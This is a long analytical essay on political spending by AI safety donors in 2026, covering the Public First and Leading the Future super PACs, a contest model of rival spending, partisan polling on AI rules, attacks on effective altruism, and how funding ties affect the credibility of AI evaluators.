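ControlAI claims that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and $500 million a year about 30%. The money would pay for campaigns like the British one in every other G7 country and in the EU institutions, as well as advertising and lobbying in the United States. On these figures, each percentage point costs an average of $5 million a year for the first $50 million and $22.5 million a year for the next $450 million. The group offers no forecasting record to support these odds,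 and one commenter thought it was "enormously overestimating" them. Another, who admired the team, thought at least 90% of its growth should be in the United States.

Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic Ventures, is offering about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals on how countries such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands can make AI safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, with final decisions due within eight weeks. The call is for researchers, writers, builders and conveners, so most of the money will probably pay for ideas and meetings rather than campaigns.

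Astralis's case for these countries is that they have leverage. Some make parts of the chip supply chain that American and Chinese labs need, and others could check whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement. It also cites Britain's AI Safety Institute, a 2025 agreement on research priorities that Singapore convened, and the EU's AI Act, which is the only one of the three that binds labs.

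### How far the law reaches

The AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a lab that earned $50 billion. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A lab would also rather keep one set of safety procedures than write a separate one for Europe. For these reasons, the EU rules are the best argument for spending abroad.

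The Commission also has to be willing to use these powers. LobbyControl reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened in March 2026 to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google under a different law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. Even if AI safety donors got every provision they wanted into EU law, enforcement could still depend on trade relations with Washington.

Britain has less leverage. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the other leading labs could withhold their best models if they disliked a British law. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) describes researchers telling MPs that Britain cannot count on access to the most advanced systems. Such warnings may make politicians want a national AI industry more than safety rules. A commenter on ControlAI's proposal made a similar objection, noting that fear of AI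 had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

These capitals can't absorb much money. Westminster has roughly 1,400 MPs and peers, and briefing each one once would take 35 years of staff time, or about £3.5 million, at the rate ControlAI's advisers have worked so far. In Brussels, €10 million a year would match Meta's lobbying budget, the largest that any company declares. Much smaller sums still make a difference. PauseAI's British branch had money only until the end of June 2026, and one reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* understood that it needed £25,000 to continue.

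Foreign donors face growing suspicion. The UK government's *Political finance* (2026) calls foreign interference "increasingly hostile and sophisticated". Two businessmen with long histories in Thailand and Hong Kong have given Reform UK £36 million each, according to a Guardian report relayed in UA.News' *Reform UK official doubted whether £72m would fall under cap*. The total is more than twice what the party may spend in the year before a general election. Reform says both gifts are legal. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Donations to Political Parties*, a peer warned that foreign billionaires could still donate through British companies with the help of relatives.

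Lobbying money from American AI safety donors is lawful, and most of these rules would not apply to it, but newspapers and opponents may be as suspicious of it as of money the rules do cover. ControlAI could face the same suspicion in Washington, since it is a London group and about three quarters of its mailing list is American. A British group that got most of its budget from Anthropic shareholders would find it even harder to convince MPs that it was not speaking for an American company.

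## How opponents respond to safety money

Anton Leicht's main worry about political giving was that it provokes opponents to spend more. The 2026 campaign is an imperfect test of this because each side had reasons to spend that were unrelated to the other, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

### Who moved first

Leading the Future announced its launch in August 2025, with $100 million and the aim of defeating candidates who wanted stricter rules (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*). It copied Fairshake's method, including its choice of advertising topics. Its advertisements would discuss the economy and immigration and might never mention AI, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The first ones, in December 2025, supported Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running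 for Congress in Texas, and attacked Alex Bores (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

Public First launched about three months after its rival, Leading the Future. Its founders meant it as a counterweight, according to The New Republic, and at first hoped to raise $50 million. Leading the Future was then planning to spend $125 million (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*). Some safety donors, such as the crypto investor Jacob Eliosoff, say the industry's political funds prompted them to give.

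The same thing happened on a larger scale in June 2026. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, a period that included Bores's defeat, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's super PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had announced only one of its two $20 million gifts by then, so most of the $80 million the group said it had raised must have come from other donors.

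The industry also spent first in the Bores race. Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by 19 February, when Public First's Democratic arm entered with $450,000 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*). By the June primary, Public First had spent nearly twice as much as its rival.

The industry looks less like the aggressor if lobbying is counted as well as election spending. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the US Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws on 1 July. Leading the Future appeared eight weeks after the Senate vote. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) also places the industry's election spending after that vote. Safety groups had worked for both results with small budgets. Their election money can't have provoked Leading the Future, but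 their success with legislators probably did. A donor who funds lobbying instead of campaigns to avoid a reaction may get one anyway if the lobbying works.

### The industry's other vehicles

The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta planned to put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, one of its state super PACs, and $20 million into another for California. Meta announced both super PACs before Public First existed, and Gold described the American Technology Excellence Project as partly an effort to counter state regulation of AI.

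Innovation Council Action is more likely to be a response to safety money, because it started in 2026, after Public First. It is a 501(c)(4) that supports the Trump administration's approach to AI rules, according to Transformer, and it reportedly planned to spend at least $100 million. But it could have started just to support Trump's policy, and he was already trying to override state AI laws in 2025.

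Announced budgets are also poor evidence of spending. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, less than half of the $125 million it had planned. A super PAC that wants to frighten candidates has good reason to announce a large budget, since it doesn't have to spend the money.

Some industry money doesn't appear in either network's totals, so an executive who stops funding a super PAC may still be spending on politics. Public Citizen calculated that the AI executives who met Trump in late September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects associated with him, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. That is almost three times the $76 million that Leading the Future's main committee had raised by 14 October, according to a filing summarised in Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*.

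### Donors who withdrew

Some OpenAI staff were objecting to Leading the Future before Bores lost. In May 2026 they pressed Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, to explain the company's links to the network. Lehane had advised on setting it up. On 1 June OpenAI published a post saying that it did not direct the network's activities and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found that people in the network described the relationship differently. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had named OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given anything.

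After the Bores race, the pressure shifted to Greg Brockman. He and his wife had planned to give the super PAC a second $25 million, about a third of what the main committee had raised, but at the end of September he told staff that they had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes his message, in which he wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages.

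Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in mid-October and started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats, according to Bloomberg (via NDTV Profit). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan).

Several groups could claim credit for this. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said progressives had worked to make Leading the Future "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby. OpenAI's employees had complained about the network's tactics and its effect on their employer's reputation. Public First's $15 million helped turn a Manhattan primary into a national story about AI billionaires, so safety money probably contributed by drawing attention to the industry's money. If Leading the Future had chosen a less sympathetic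 target, the same $15 million might not have influenced Brockman.

Even some of the industry's sympathisers thought Leading the Future was wrong to target Bores. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as its head of strategic futures, suggested that the group might have done better to back Bores, because the winner, Micah Lasher, supports a moratorium on data centres. Encode AI republished the article that quoted Ball.

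Candidates have also found the network's support awkward. Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, responded to its endorsement by telling reporters that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that her office sent a friendlier statement shortly after the reporters asked the network for comment, then revised it several times. One of the network's committees had spent $292,419 on advertisements for her. She evidently thought voters disliked the money but that it was still worth having.

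### Plans for 2028

Both networks intend to continue. In a November memo, Public First called Leading the Future's midterm results a serious failure but warned that the technology industry would keep campaigning, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США*. Public First wants to be ready to discredit and defeat industry-funded campaigns. Leading the Future says on its website that it wants to build a lasting political force for American leadership in technology. It starts with perhaps $20–30 million. The memo gives $30 million, while the network's main committee reported $23.8 million on 14 October.

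Some safety donors are urging Carson to run for the Democratic nomination himself. McHugh reported that Carson was likely to run, though he last served in Congress in 2005 and even a supporter rated his chances as slim. A new party rule will require Democratic candidates who want to join the official debates to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and 501(c)(4)s, including ones that support them. If safety donors spent heavily on Carson through a super PAC, he might have to disown the spending. The rule does not cover advertisements that deal only with an issue, so both networks have a reason to move money towards those during the primaries.

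In October, Anthropic began hiring for a "presidential engagement" effort to directly advise serious contenders in both parties on AI policy (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million in the midterms, has started a $1.1 million project on how Democrats should talk to voters about AI (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*).

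### A simple model of the contest

Economists often describe this kind of rivalry with a contest model, which Gordon Tullock popularized in 1980. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so if the safety side spends x and the industry spends y, the safety side wins with probability x/(x + y).

The networks' own totals for 2026 are $63 million for Public First and $54 million for Leading the Future. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined total, the safety side's chance is 63/117, or 53.8%. If Public First spends another $10 million and its rival adds nothing, that chance rises to 73/127, or 57.5%. If its rival matches the $10 million, the chance falls to 73/137, or 53.3%, because equal additions make the lead proportionally smaller. The two sides would then have spent another $20 million to lower the safety side's chance by about half a point.

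The model can also be used to estimate how much a rational rival would add. Suppose Leading the Future's donors value winning at V dollars and Public First spends x. The donors do best on average by spending √(Vx) − x. Their $54 million is the best reply to Public First's $63 million if V is about $217 million. With the same V, they would respond to $73 million from Public First by cutting their own spending slightly, to about $53 million. But if Public First had spent only $20 million, they would have spent $46 million, and another $10 million from Public First would have drawn almost $5 million more from them. In this model, a side responds to new opposing money by spending more if it is ahead and less if it is behind. Adding money to a small safety budget would therefore provoke more industry spending than adding the same amount to a large one.

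| Assumption | Safety side's chance now | After $10 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stands still | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| Rival matches | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Rival chooses its best reply | 53.8% | 58.0% |
| Rival stands still, influence grows with the square root of spending | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Rival stands still, public opinion is worth $50 million to the safety side | 67.7% | 69.5% |

The $217 million is a reason to distrust the model. Andreessen Horowitz alone has billions of dollars invested in AI, so if a share of spending bought the same share of the outcome, we would expect the industry to have spent far more. Its donors may not believe that money decides AI law, or each may prefer to let the others pay, since every AI company benefits from light rules whether or not it donates.

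Money also does less for a side that voters already favour, as they now favour safeguards. In the last row of the table, that side has a head start worth $50 million, an invented figure. The extra $10 million then adds less than two points, about half as much as in the first row.

A bigger problem is that the model has one winner and one prize. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so 53.8% of the money does not buy a 53.8% chance of passing a safety law. The safety side would be trying to block a preemption bill, and might succeed with much less than half the money. It makes more sense to apply the model to each bill separately, with better odds for the side trying to block it.

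Adding up national totals can also mislead, because the two networks mostly spent on different races. By late June, after 35 elections, New York's 12th district was the only race they had both fought over (Fortune, 2026).

Finally, the model assumes each dollar helps the side that spends it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*), and he finished with 35%. Calvin is an advocate, and Public First's advertising explains part of the rise. But Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had already called the attack a boost for Bores in November, months before Public First spent anything on him. Weigel contrasted AI with crypto, which few Americans own and few had strong feelings about. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular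 failure of the first AI Super PAC*, likewise argued that the crypto playbook doesn't work for AI. If industry attacks sometimes help their targets, provoking one hurts the safety side less than the model implies.

### Whether one side's money causes the other's

There is less research on whether opponents match each other's spending than the common "arms race" metaphor suggests. Gary Jacobson's work on House races found that incumbents spend more when their challengers do, but it covers candidates competing for one seat, not interest groups. The best-known study of interest groups, by David Austen-Smith and John Wright in 1994, examined the lobbying over Robert Bork's failed nomination to the Supreme Court. It concluded that groups lobbied senators who already agreed with them mainly to counteract opponents who were lobbying the same senators. Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech disputed this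 in 1996, arguing that the data also fitted other explanations. None of this work shows how many dollars a rival adds for each dollar spent against it. Even a close correlation between rivals' spending would not show that one side was responding to the other, because a tight race attracts money to both.

The dates of the 2026 gifts suggest that safety money had a small effect on opponents' spending. On 13 February, the day after Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First, the Los Angeles Times reported $50 million in donations to Leading the Future. Those donations were about two thirds of what the main committee had raised by mid-October, and much of the rest had been promised earlier. The industry's spending fell after the safety side's fundraising surged in June. Leading the Future's main committee still had $31.5 million at mid-year, according to Axios, so it could have spent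 more that autumn if it had wanted to match Public First.

The Bores race gives a rough upper limit on how much industry spending safety money provokes. Leading the Future spent about $7 million there after Public First entered, and Public First spent $15 million. If the whole $7 million was a reaction, each safety dollar drew about 47 cents from the industry. The true figure is probably lower, because Leading the Future had said in December, before Public First spent anything on Bores, that more advertisements would follow. Before the race, Eric Neyman guessed that opponents would spend about 34 cents for each extra dollar Bores raised. Both figures are well below full matching but much too large to ignore when estimating what a donation achieves.

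So far, opponents' spending has more clearly prompted safety spending than the reverse. Public First exists because of Leading the Future, and its best fundraising came after an attack. Safety money may now start to draw more opposing money. Leading the Future announced its plans when AI safety donors had little money in politics, and its backers now know about the Anthropic fortunes. It has tens of millions in the bank and can tell donors that it faces a richer opponent, which is a good fundraising pitch if they still think election spending works.

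Public First could measure how much industry spending its entry into a race provokes. Suppose it likes 20 House primaries about equally and can afford ten. If it picked the ten by lottery, it could compare industry spending in those races with industry spending in the other ten. Super PACs have to report large independent expenditures within 48 hours, so it would be easy to tell who spent first. With only ten races in each group, the comparison could detect only a large reaction, and Public First would have to stick to the lottery even if one of the other races became attractive.

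A lottery would miss money that industry donors give nationally because they fear the safety side's growing wealth. The dates of large gifts are more useful for detecting that reaction. Most Anthropic employees can start selling shares in spring 2027, a date set by the stock market listing rather than by political events. If large gifts to Leading the Future arrive soon after safety donors start spending those proceeds, and similar companies outside AI do not increase their political giving at the same time, that would be strong evidence of a reaction. Industry donors who expect the money could give earlier, so a lack of new gifts that summer would be weaker evidence that they don't react.

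## Partisan division and the credibility of safety research

Spending safety money on politics could also do damage regardless of how much the industry spends in reply. If voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party's legislators will have little reason to support it. Researchers may also lose influence if officials suspect them of working for a political network.

### How far apart the parties are

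In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). By June 2026 the figures were 49% and 56%, the first time Democrats had been more concerned than Republicans. Most of the change since 2023 was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties hardly changed.

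The table combines Pew's result with four other recent polls that asked about speed and rules: an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a Fox News survey (2026), and *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation.

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
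| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | About 75% | About 50% |
| Government should do more to regulate AI | Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia only, October 2026 | 82% | 61% |
| Protecting the public matters more than innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% |
| The US should coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | About 60% | About 40% |
| A new federal agency should oversee AI | Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | 85% | 79% |
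| AI that makes critical decisions should first pass a government test | Program for Public Consultation, July 2026 | 82% | 78% |

Republicans support specific safeguards almost as much as Democrats do. The parties differ more over the pace of development and over working with other governments. Question wording explains some of this difference. The Maryland researchers found large majorities in both parties for a treaty on large-scale AI, while Fox News asked people to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting alone.

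The partisan gap on AI rules may have widened slightly. In August 2025 the Maryland group found that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported government certification of AI (RCR Wireless, *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation*, 2025). When it asked about a government test in 2026, support was four points higher among Democrats than Republicans, though the two questions may not have been identical. Democrats were already well ahead on "strict" regulation in an April 2025 survey, by 66% to 54% (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025).

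Trust in the US to regulate AI also differs by party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. In the same survey, the share was 54% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats (Mahoning Matters, 2025). The gap probably has more to do with who was president than with AI, so it could reverse if a Democrat takes office in 2029.

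In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage on the issue in September 2026. If Democrats believe they have this advantage, they will campaign on AI more often, and Republican voters may start to treat regulation as a Democratic idea.

### The administration's campaign against effective altruism

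The Trump administration was hostile to safety advocates before they had much money in politics. Vice President JD Vance had already suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity (Axios' *New AI battle* (2025)). Sacks was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" by November, as Roytburg reported, three months before Anthropic's first gift to Public First.

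Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use its models for some purposes. By May 2026 the White House was moving towards reconciliation because it considered the company's models too powerful to ignore (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

The quarrel restarted in September, and this time it spread to effective altruism as a whole. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and days later Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its head, Pete Hegseth, mocked "defective altruism", according to Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, a republished Economist editorial. A White House memo described the movement as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, according to Axios, as cited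 in Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). The memo also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Some effective altruists fund work on farmed shrimp welfare.

The timing suggests that the labs' warnings set this off. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts over 10,000 posts on X into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult or criticising METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each line of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston is a critic of the industry and chose accounts that were already pushing these arguments, so his data cannot show how common the attacks were, but they help date them. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas inspired effective altruism, gives a similar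 order of events in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, and so does The Dossier from the hostile side. Public First's earlier announcement, in the summer, that it had raised $80 million drew no comparable reaction.

Political spending still affected the campaign in two ways. Accounts tied to two of the industry's political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, helped spread the attacks. Donors' political giving also gave the attackers material. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacked the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to cover AI, by listing the tens of millions of dollars that Dustin Moskovitz had given to help Democrats. Moskovitz's money reaches Tarbell through Coefficient Giving. The journalists had no part in his political gifts, but the article used those gifts to discredit their work.

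The public remained worried about AI despite the attacks. Two weeks after they began, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Polls have not yet shown whether the attacks changed Republicans' views in particular. Pew asked its question in June, too early to measure their effect.

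### What happened to climate change

President Trump wrote that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about the climate, and that "now they’re on to the next one" (Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026)).

In 1997, nearly half of Republicans and nearly half of Democrats told Gallup that global warming had begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, while the share of Republicans had slipped to about four in ten. Jon Krosnick and colleagues recorded an early part of this split by interviewing Americans before and after the Clinton White House campaigned for a climate treaty in autumn 1997. Belief in warming rose from 73% to 87% among strong Democrats and hardly changed among strong Republicans, so the campaign left the country more divided.

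A later study by Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that public concern about climate change followed the economy and the positions politicians took in public. Extreme weather had no measurable effect, and scientific information had very little. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of news coverage and concluded that Republican voters had reacted mainly against Democratic politicians. Sceptical statements by Republican politicians were fairly rare in the news when Republican voters' doubts took hold.

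If Merkley and Stecula are right, loud Democratic support for AI safety could push Republican voters away even if Republican politicians say little. Pew's figures fit that explanation, since the most ideological voters in each party moved most. But the evidence is a correlation over time, and Trump's enthusiasm for AI since 2025 would produce the same pattern. Republicans also started out more worried about AI than Democrats, which may matter.

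### Keeping Republicans involved

Public First built its network to avoid this outcome, with one super PAC for each party. McHugh reported that more Americans think Amodei is a Republican than think he is a Democrat. Many of them are presumably guessing, but the public does not yet associate Anthropic with the Democrats.

Some experimental evidence supports the two-party approach. In a 2022 study led by Alexandra Flores, about 13,000 people in seven countries judged pandemic policies that the researchers attributed to different sponsors. People on both sides supported a policy more when it came from experts or a bipartisan coalition than when it came from the opposing party's politicians. But two super PACs with a common owner are not quite a bipartisan coalition, and voters who see an advertisement from one may never hear of the other.

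Conservative groups may be more convincing to Republicans. The Alliance for Secure AI runs a Faith Coalition for religious leaders, and its head, Brendan Steinhauser, managed Senator John Cornyn's campaign. He told Shapira that the movement could avoid becoming a Democratic cause because Republicans such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Senator Josh Hawley were already committed to it. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most advanced models to federal testing. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, according to Eichen and colleagues.

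Republicans had much less room to disagree with their party on climate than they have had on AI. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by about 70% to 30%, though his vote for the bank bailout also hurt him. In June 2026, Doug Fiefia won his Utah primary by almost the same margin, four months after the White House had attacked his AI bill. As long as Republicans who resist the White House on AI can win primaries, the issue has not become as partisan as climate change. The swing against Republicans in November may weaken their independence on AI, because several of the candidates Public First had supported lost.

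Shapira, who had never had strong party loyalties, says he announced he was a Republican partly because he feared Senate Democrats were turning AI safety into a fight with Trump. A donor can make a similar choice on a larger scale by funding conservative organisations before buying more advertisements against Republican incumbents.

### Attacking Democratic incumbents

Some Democrats worry instead that attacks on their own incumbents help Republicans, as they complained when Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez.

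Attacking a Democrat is less risky in a safe seat's primary, where it replaces one Democrat with another, than in a competitive general election, where it could give the seat to a Republican and, in a close year, change who runs the House. Democratic primary voters may also be receptive. In a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to block state AI laws, and 15% said more likely (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*). The poll may overstate the effect, because Demand Progress campaigns against blocking those laws and people often exaggerate how much a politician's vote on one issue would sway them.

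### Experiments on trust in scientists

In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer the economist Floyd Zhang ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans, showing some a summary of the endorsement and the rest an article about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement sharply reduced trust in Nature and slightly reduced trust in scientists generally. Seeing the endorsement also reduced the number of Trump supporters who asked for Nature's articles about COVID-19, when offered them, by more than a third. Biden supporters' trust in the journal rose little or not at all, and the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

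Advocating a policy seems to damage a scientist's credibility much less. In a 2017 study, John Kotcher and four colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to demanding a particular policy. His credibility stayed about the same when he urged limits on carbon emissions from power plants, and fell only when he called for more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the six posts.

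The two studies are compatible because Zhang tested an institution's support for a candidate in a bitter election, while Kotcher's team tested one person's opinion on an issue. Together they suggest that an evaluator can recommend mandatory testing without losing much trust, but should not endorse candidates. The nuclear result suggests that the effect on trust also depends on the policy, and people might react to a call to halt AI training more as they did to nuclear power than to emission limits.

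Neither experiment tested a research group whose funder also pays for campaigns. Such a group has not endorsed a candidate itself, so most people would probably react less strongly to it than Trump supporters did to Nature's endorsement. Congressional staff know more about who funds whom and may react more strongly than the public. An experiment could test this by giving staff the same evaluation report with different descriptions of its funders.

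### Research groups that share a funder

Redwood Research is an example of how the problem could arise. It investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving provides much of its funding, as Stan reported. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. None of this is evidence against Redwood's findings, but an OpenAI ally who disliked them could attack Redwood's funding without answering its report. The Economist observed in an editorial that critics of AI doomerism find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball".

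Evaluators have already faced such attacks. In part of a September programme, the conservative radio host Erick Erickson presented Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as part of a movement that wants to protect Anthropic from competitors (*The Resurgent Doomers*). Moving money towards Democrats would not protect the researchers from critics on the left. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that effective altruism gives very rich people a moral excuse for accumulating power.

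Politico's polling found that Americans do not notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, according to McHugh. Anthropic bars Public First Action from spending the company's gifts on elections, but this rule is therefore unlikely to reassure many voters. Voters are also unlikely to distinguish a nonprofit that Anthropic funds from one that only its former employees fund.

Sacks and Erickson accuse labs of spending money to get rules too strict for small rivals to meet, while some safety advocates accuse them of spending it to get rules mild enough to suit Anthropic.

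The laws passed so far give little support to the first charge. California's $500 million revenue threshold mostly spares the start-ups that the law is accused of suppressing, and Anthropic opposed the licensing proposal for the state's ballot. Zvi, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the safety movement, adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that labs running a scare campaign would not discourage their own staff from speaking about the danger. That is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere company can still prefer rules that suit it, so the argument does much less to answer the second charge.

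The second charge is easier to test over time. Some critics predict that Anthropic shares will provide more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years, and that groups recommending binding limits on the labs will grow more slowly than the rest. These critics would be wrong if most of the money came from elsewhere and funded groups won rules that constrained Anthropic.

### Donation records and government jobs

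Campaigns have to report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, and the FEC publishes the records online. If a researcher gives to a candidate in 2026, the record will still be online when she applies for a government post in 2035.

The risk is greatest for political appointees, whom an administration may choose for their loyalty. In May 2025 Trump withdrew Jared Isaacman's nomination to run NASA and later complained that he had given to Democrats. Trump's quarrel with Isaacman's friend Elon Musk may have mattered more. Trump nominated Isaacman again that November and the Senate confirmed him, so a record of donating to Democrats is a handicap but doesn't always keep a nominee out of office.

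Federal law protects career civil servants from political discrimination. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found that appointees changed with the president's party while career staff hardly did. The data predate the current administration's efforts to make career officials in policy jobs easier to dismiss, so applicants now may face more risk than they suggest.

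Eric Neyman guesses that the $8.5 million price of Alex Bores's seat could instead start ten AI policy careers, which gives a rough idea of when donating is a mistake. If the ten careers together are worth half as much as the seat, one career is worth $425,000 in launch-day donations, and a $7,000 gift is worth 1.6% of a career. A donor would then do better to keep the money if giving it lowers their chance of a policy career by more than 1.6 percentage points. That is a small drop, so people who seriously want to work in government should probably not donate to candidates, though the threshold is only as reliable as Neyman's guess.

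Donors who may later apply for government jobs can give to a 501(c)(4), a gift that usually stays private, or give to both parties, which makes their record look less partisan. Neither option helps much if the administration objects to an applicant's former employer or links to effective altruism.

### Safeguards

Not endorsing candidates has the best experimental support, from Zhang's study. Charities already have to follow this rule, but their leaders may donate and endorse as private citizens. No experiment has tested whether a director's personal donations reduce readers' trust in her institute.

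Medicine offers strong indirect evidence for separate funders. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached conclusions favourable to the product about a third more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Adding more funders may not remove suspicion of a sponsor's influence. In experiments by John Besley and colleagues, people distrusted health research partnerships that included a company even when universities or government agencies also took part. An evaluator concerned about its reputation may therefore have to refuse money from lab shareholders and super PAC donors altogether, which would exclude much of the new funding.

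The evidence for disclosure is mixed. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and the doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when the summary disclosed industry funding, even if the trial was rigorous, so disclosure can lead people to discount good work. In a laboratory study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers required to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their listeners did not correct enough for the bias. Disclosure still protects a group from having an opponent reveal its funding first.

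Firewalls, which are rules that keep funders and political staff away from research decisions, have the weakest evidence. Besley's team found that describing procedures for managing conflicts of interest did little to make research seem fairer. A firewall may still protect the research itself, since a funder who cannot see results early cannot press anyone to change them.

Publishing an evaluation's test tasks, raw results and methods would let a sceptical official check it without trusting the funder. Evaluators cannot always publish all of this, because test questions can end up in the next model's training data and details of dangerous capabilities can help attackers. They could instead give the full material to a government testing body, or to a reviewer the lab under investigation helped choose.

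## How much money AI politics can use

Even if donors accepted every risk to the movement's credibility, they would still need to know how much money politics can use. The new AI philanthropy may reach tens of billions of dollars a year, and nobody has shown that even one billion could be spent well on AI politics.

### What can be spent

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, estimates that federal elections cost about $8.9 billion in 2022 and nearly $16 billion in 2024. Federal lobbying cost another $4.4 billion in 2024. The $117 million that the two AI networks claim to have spent in 2026 is about 1.3% of the 2022 election total and about a quarter of the $445 million that Elon Musk spent in 2026. Even so, NDTV Profit counted both networks among the year's top single-issue outside groups.

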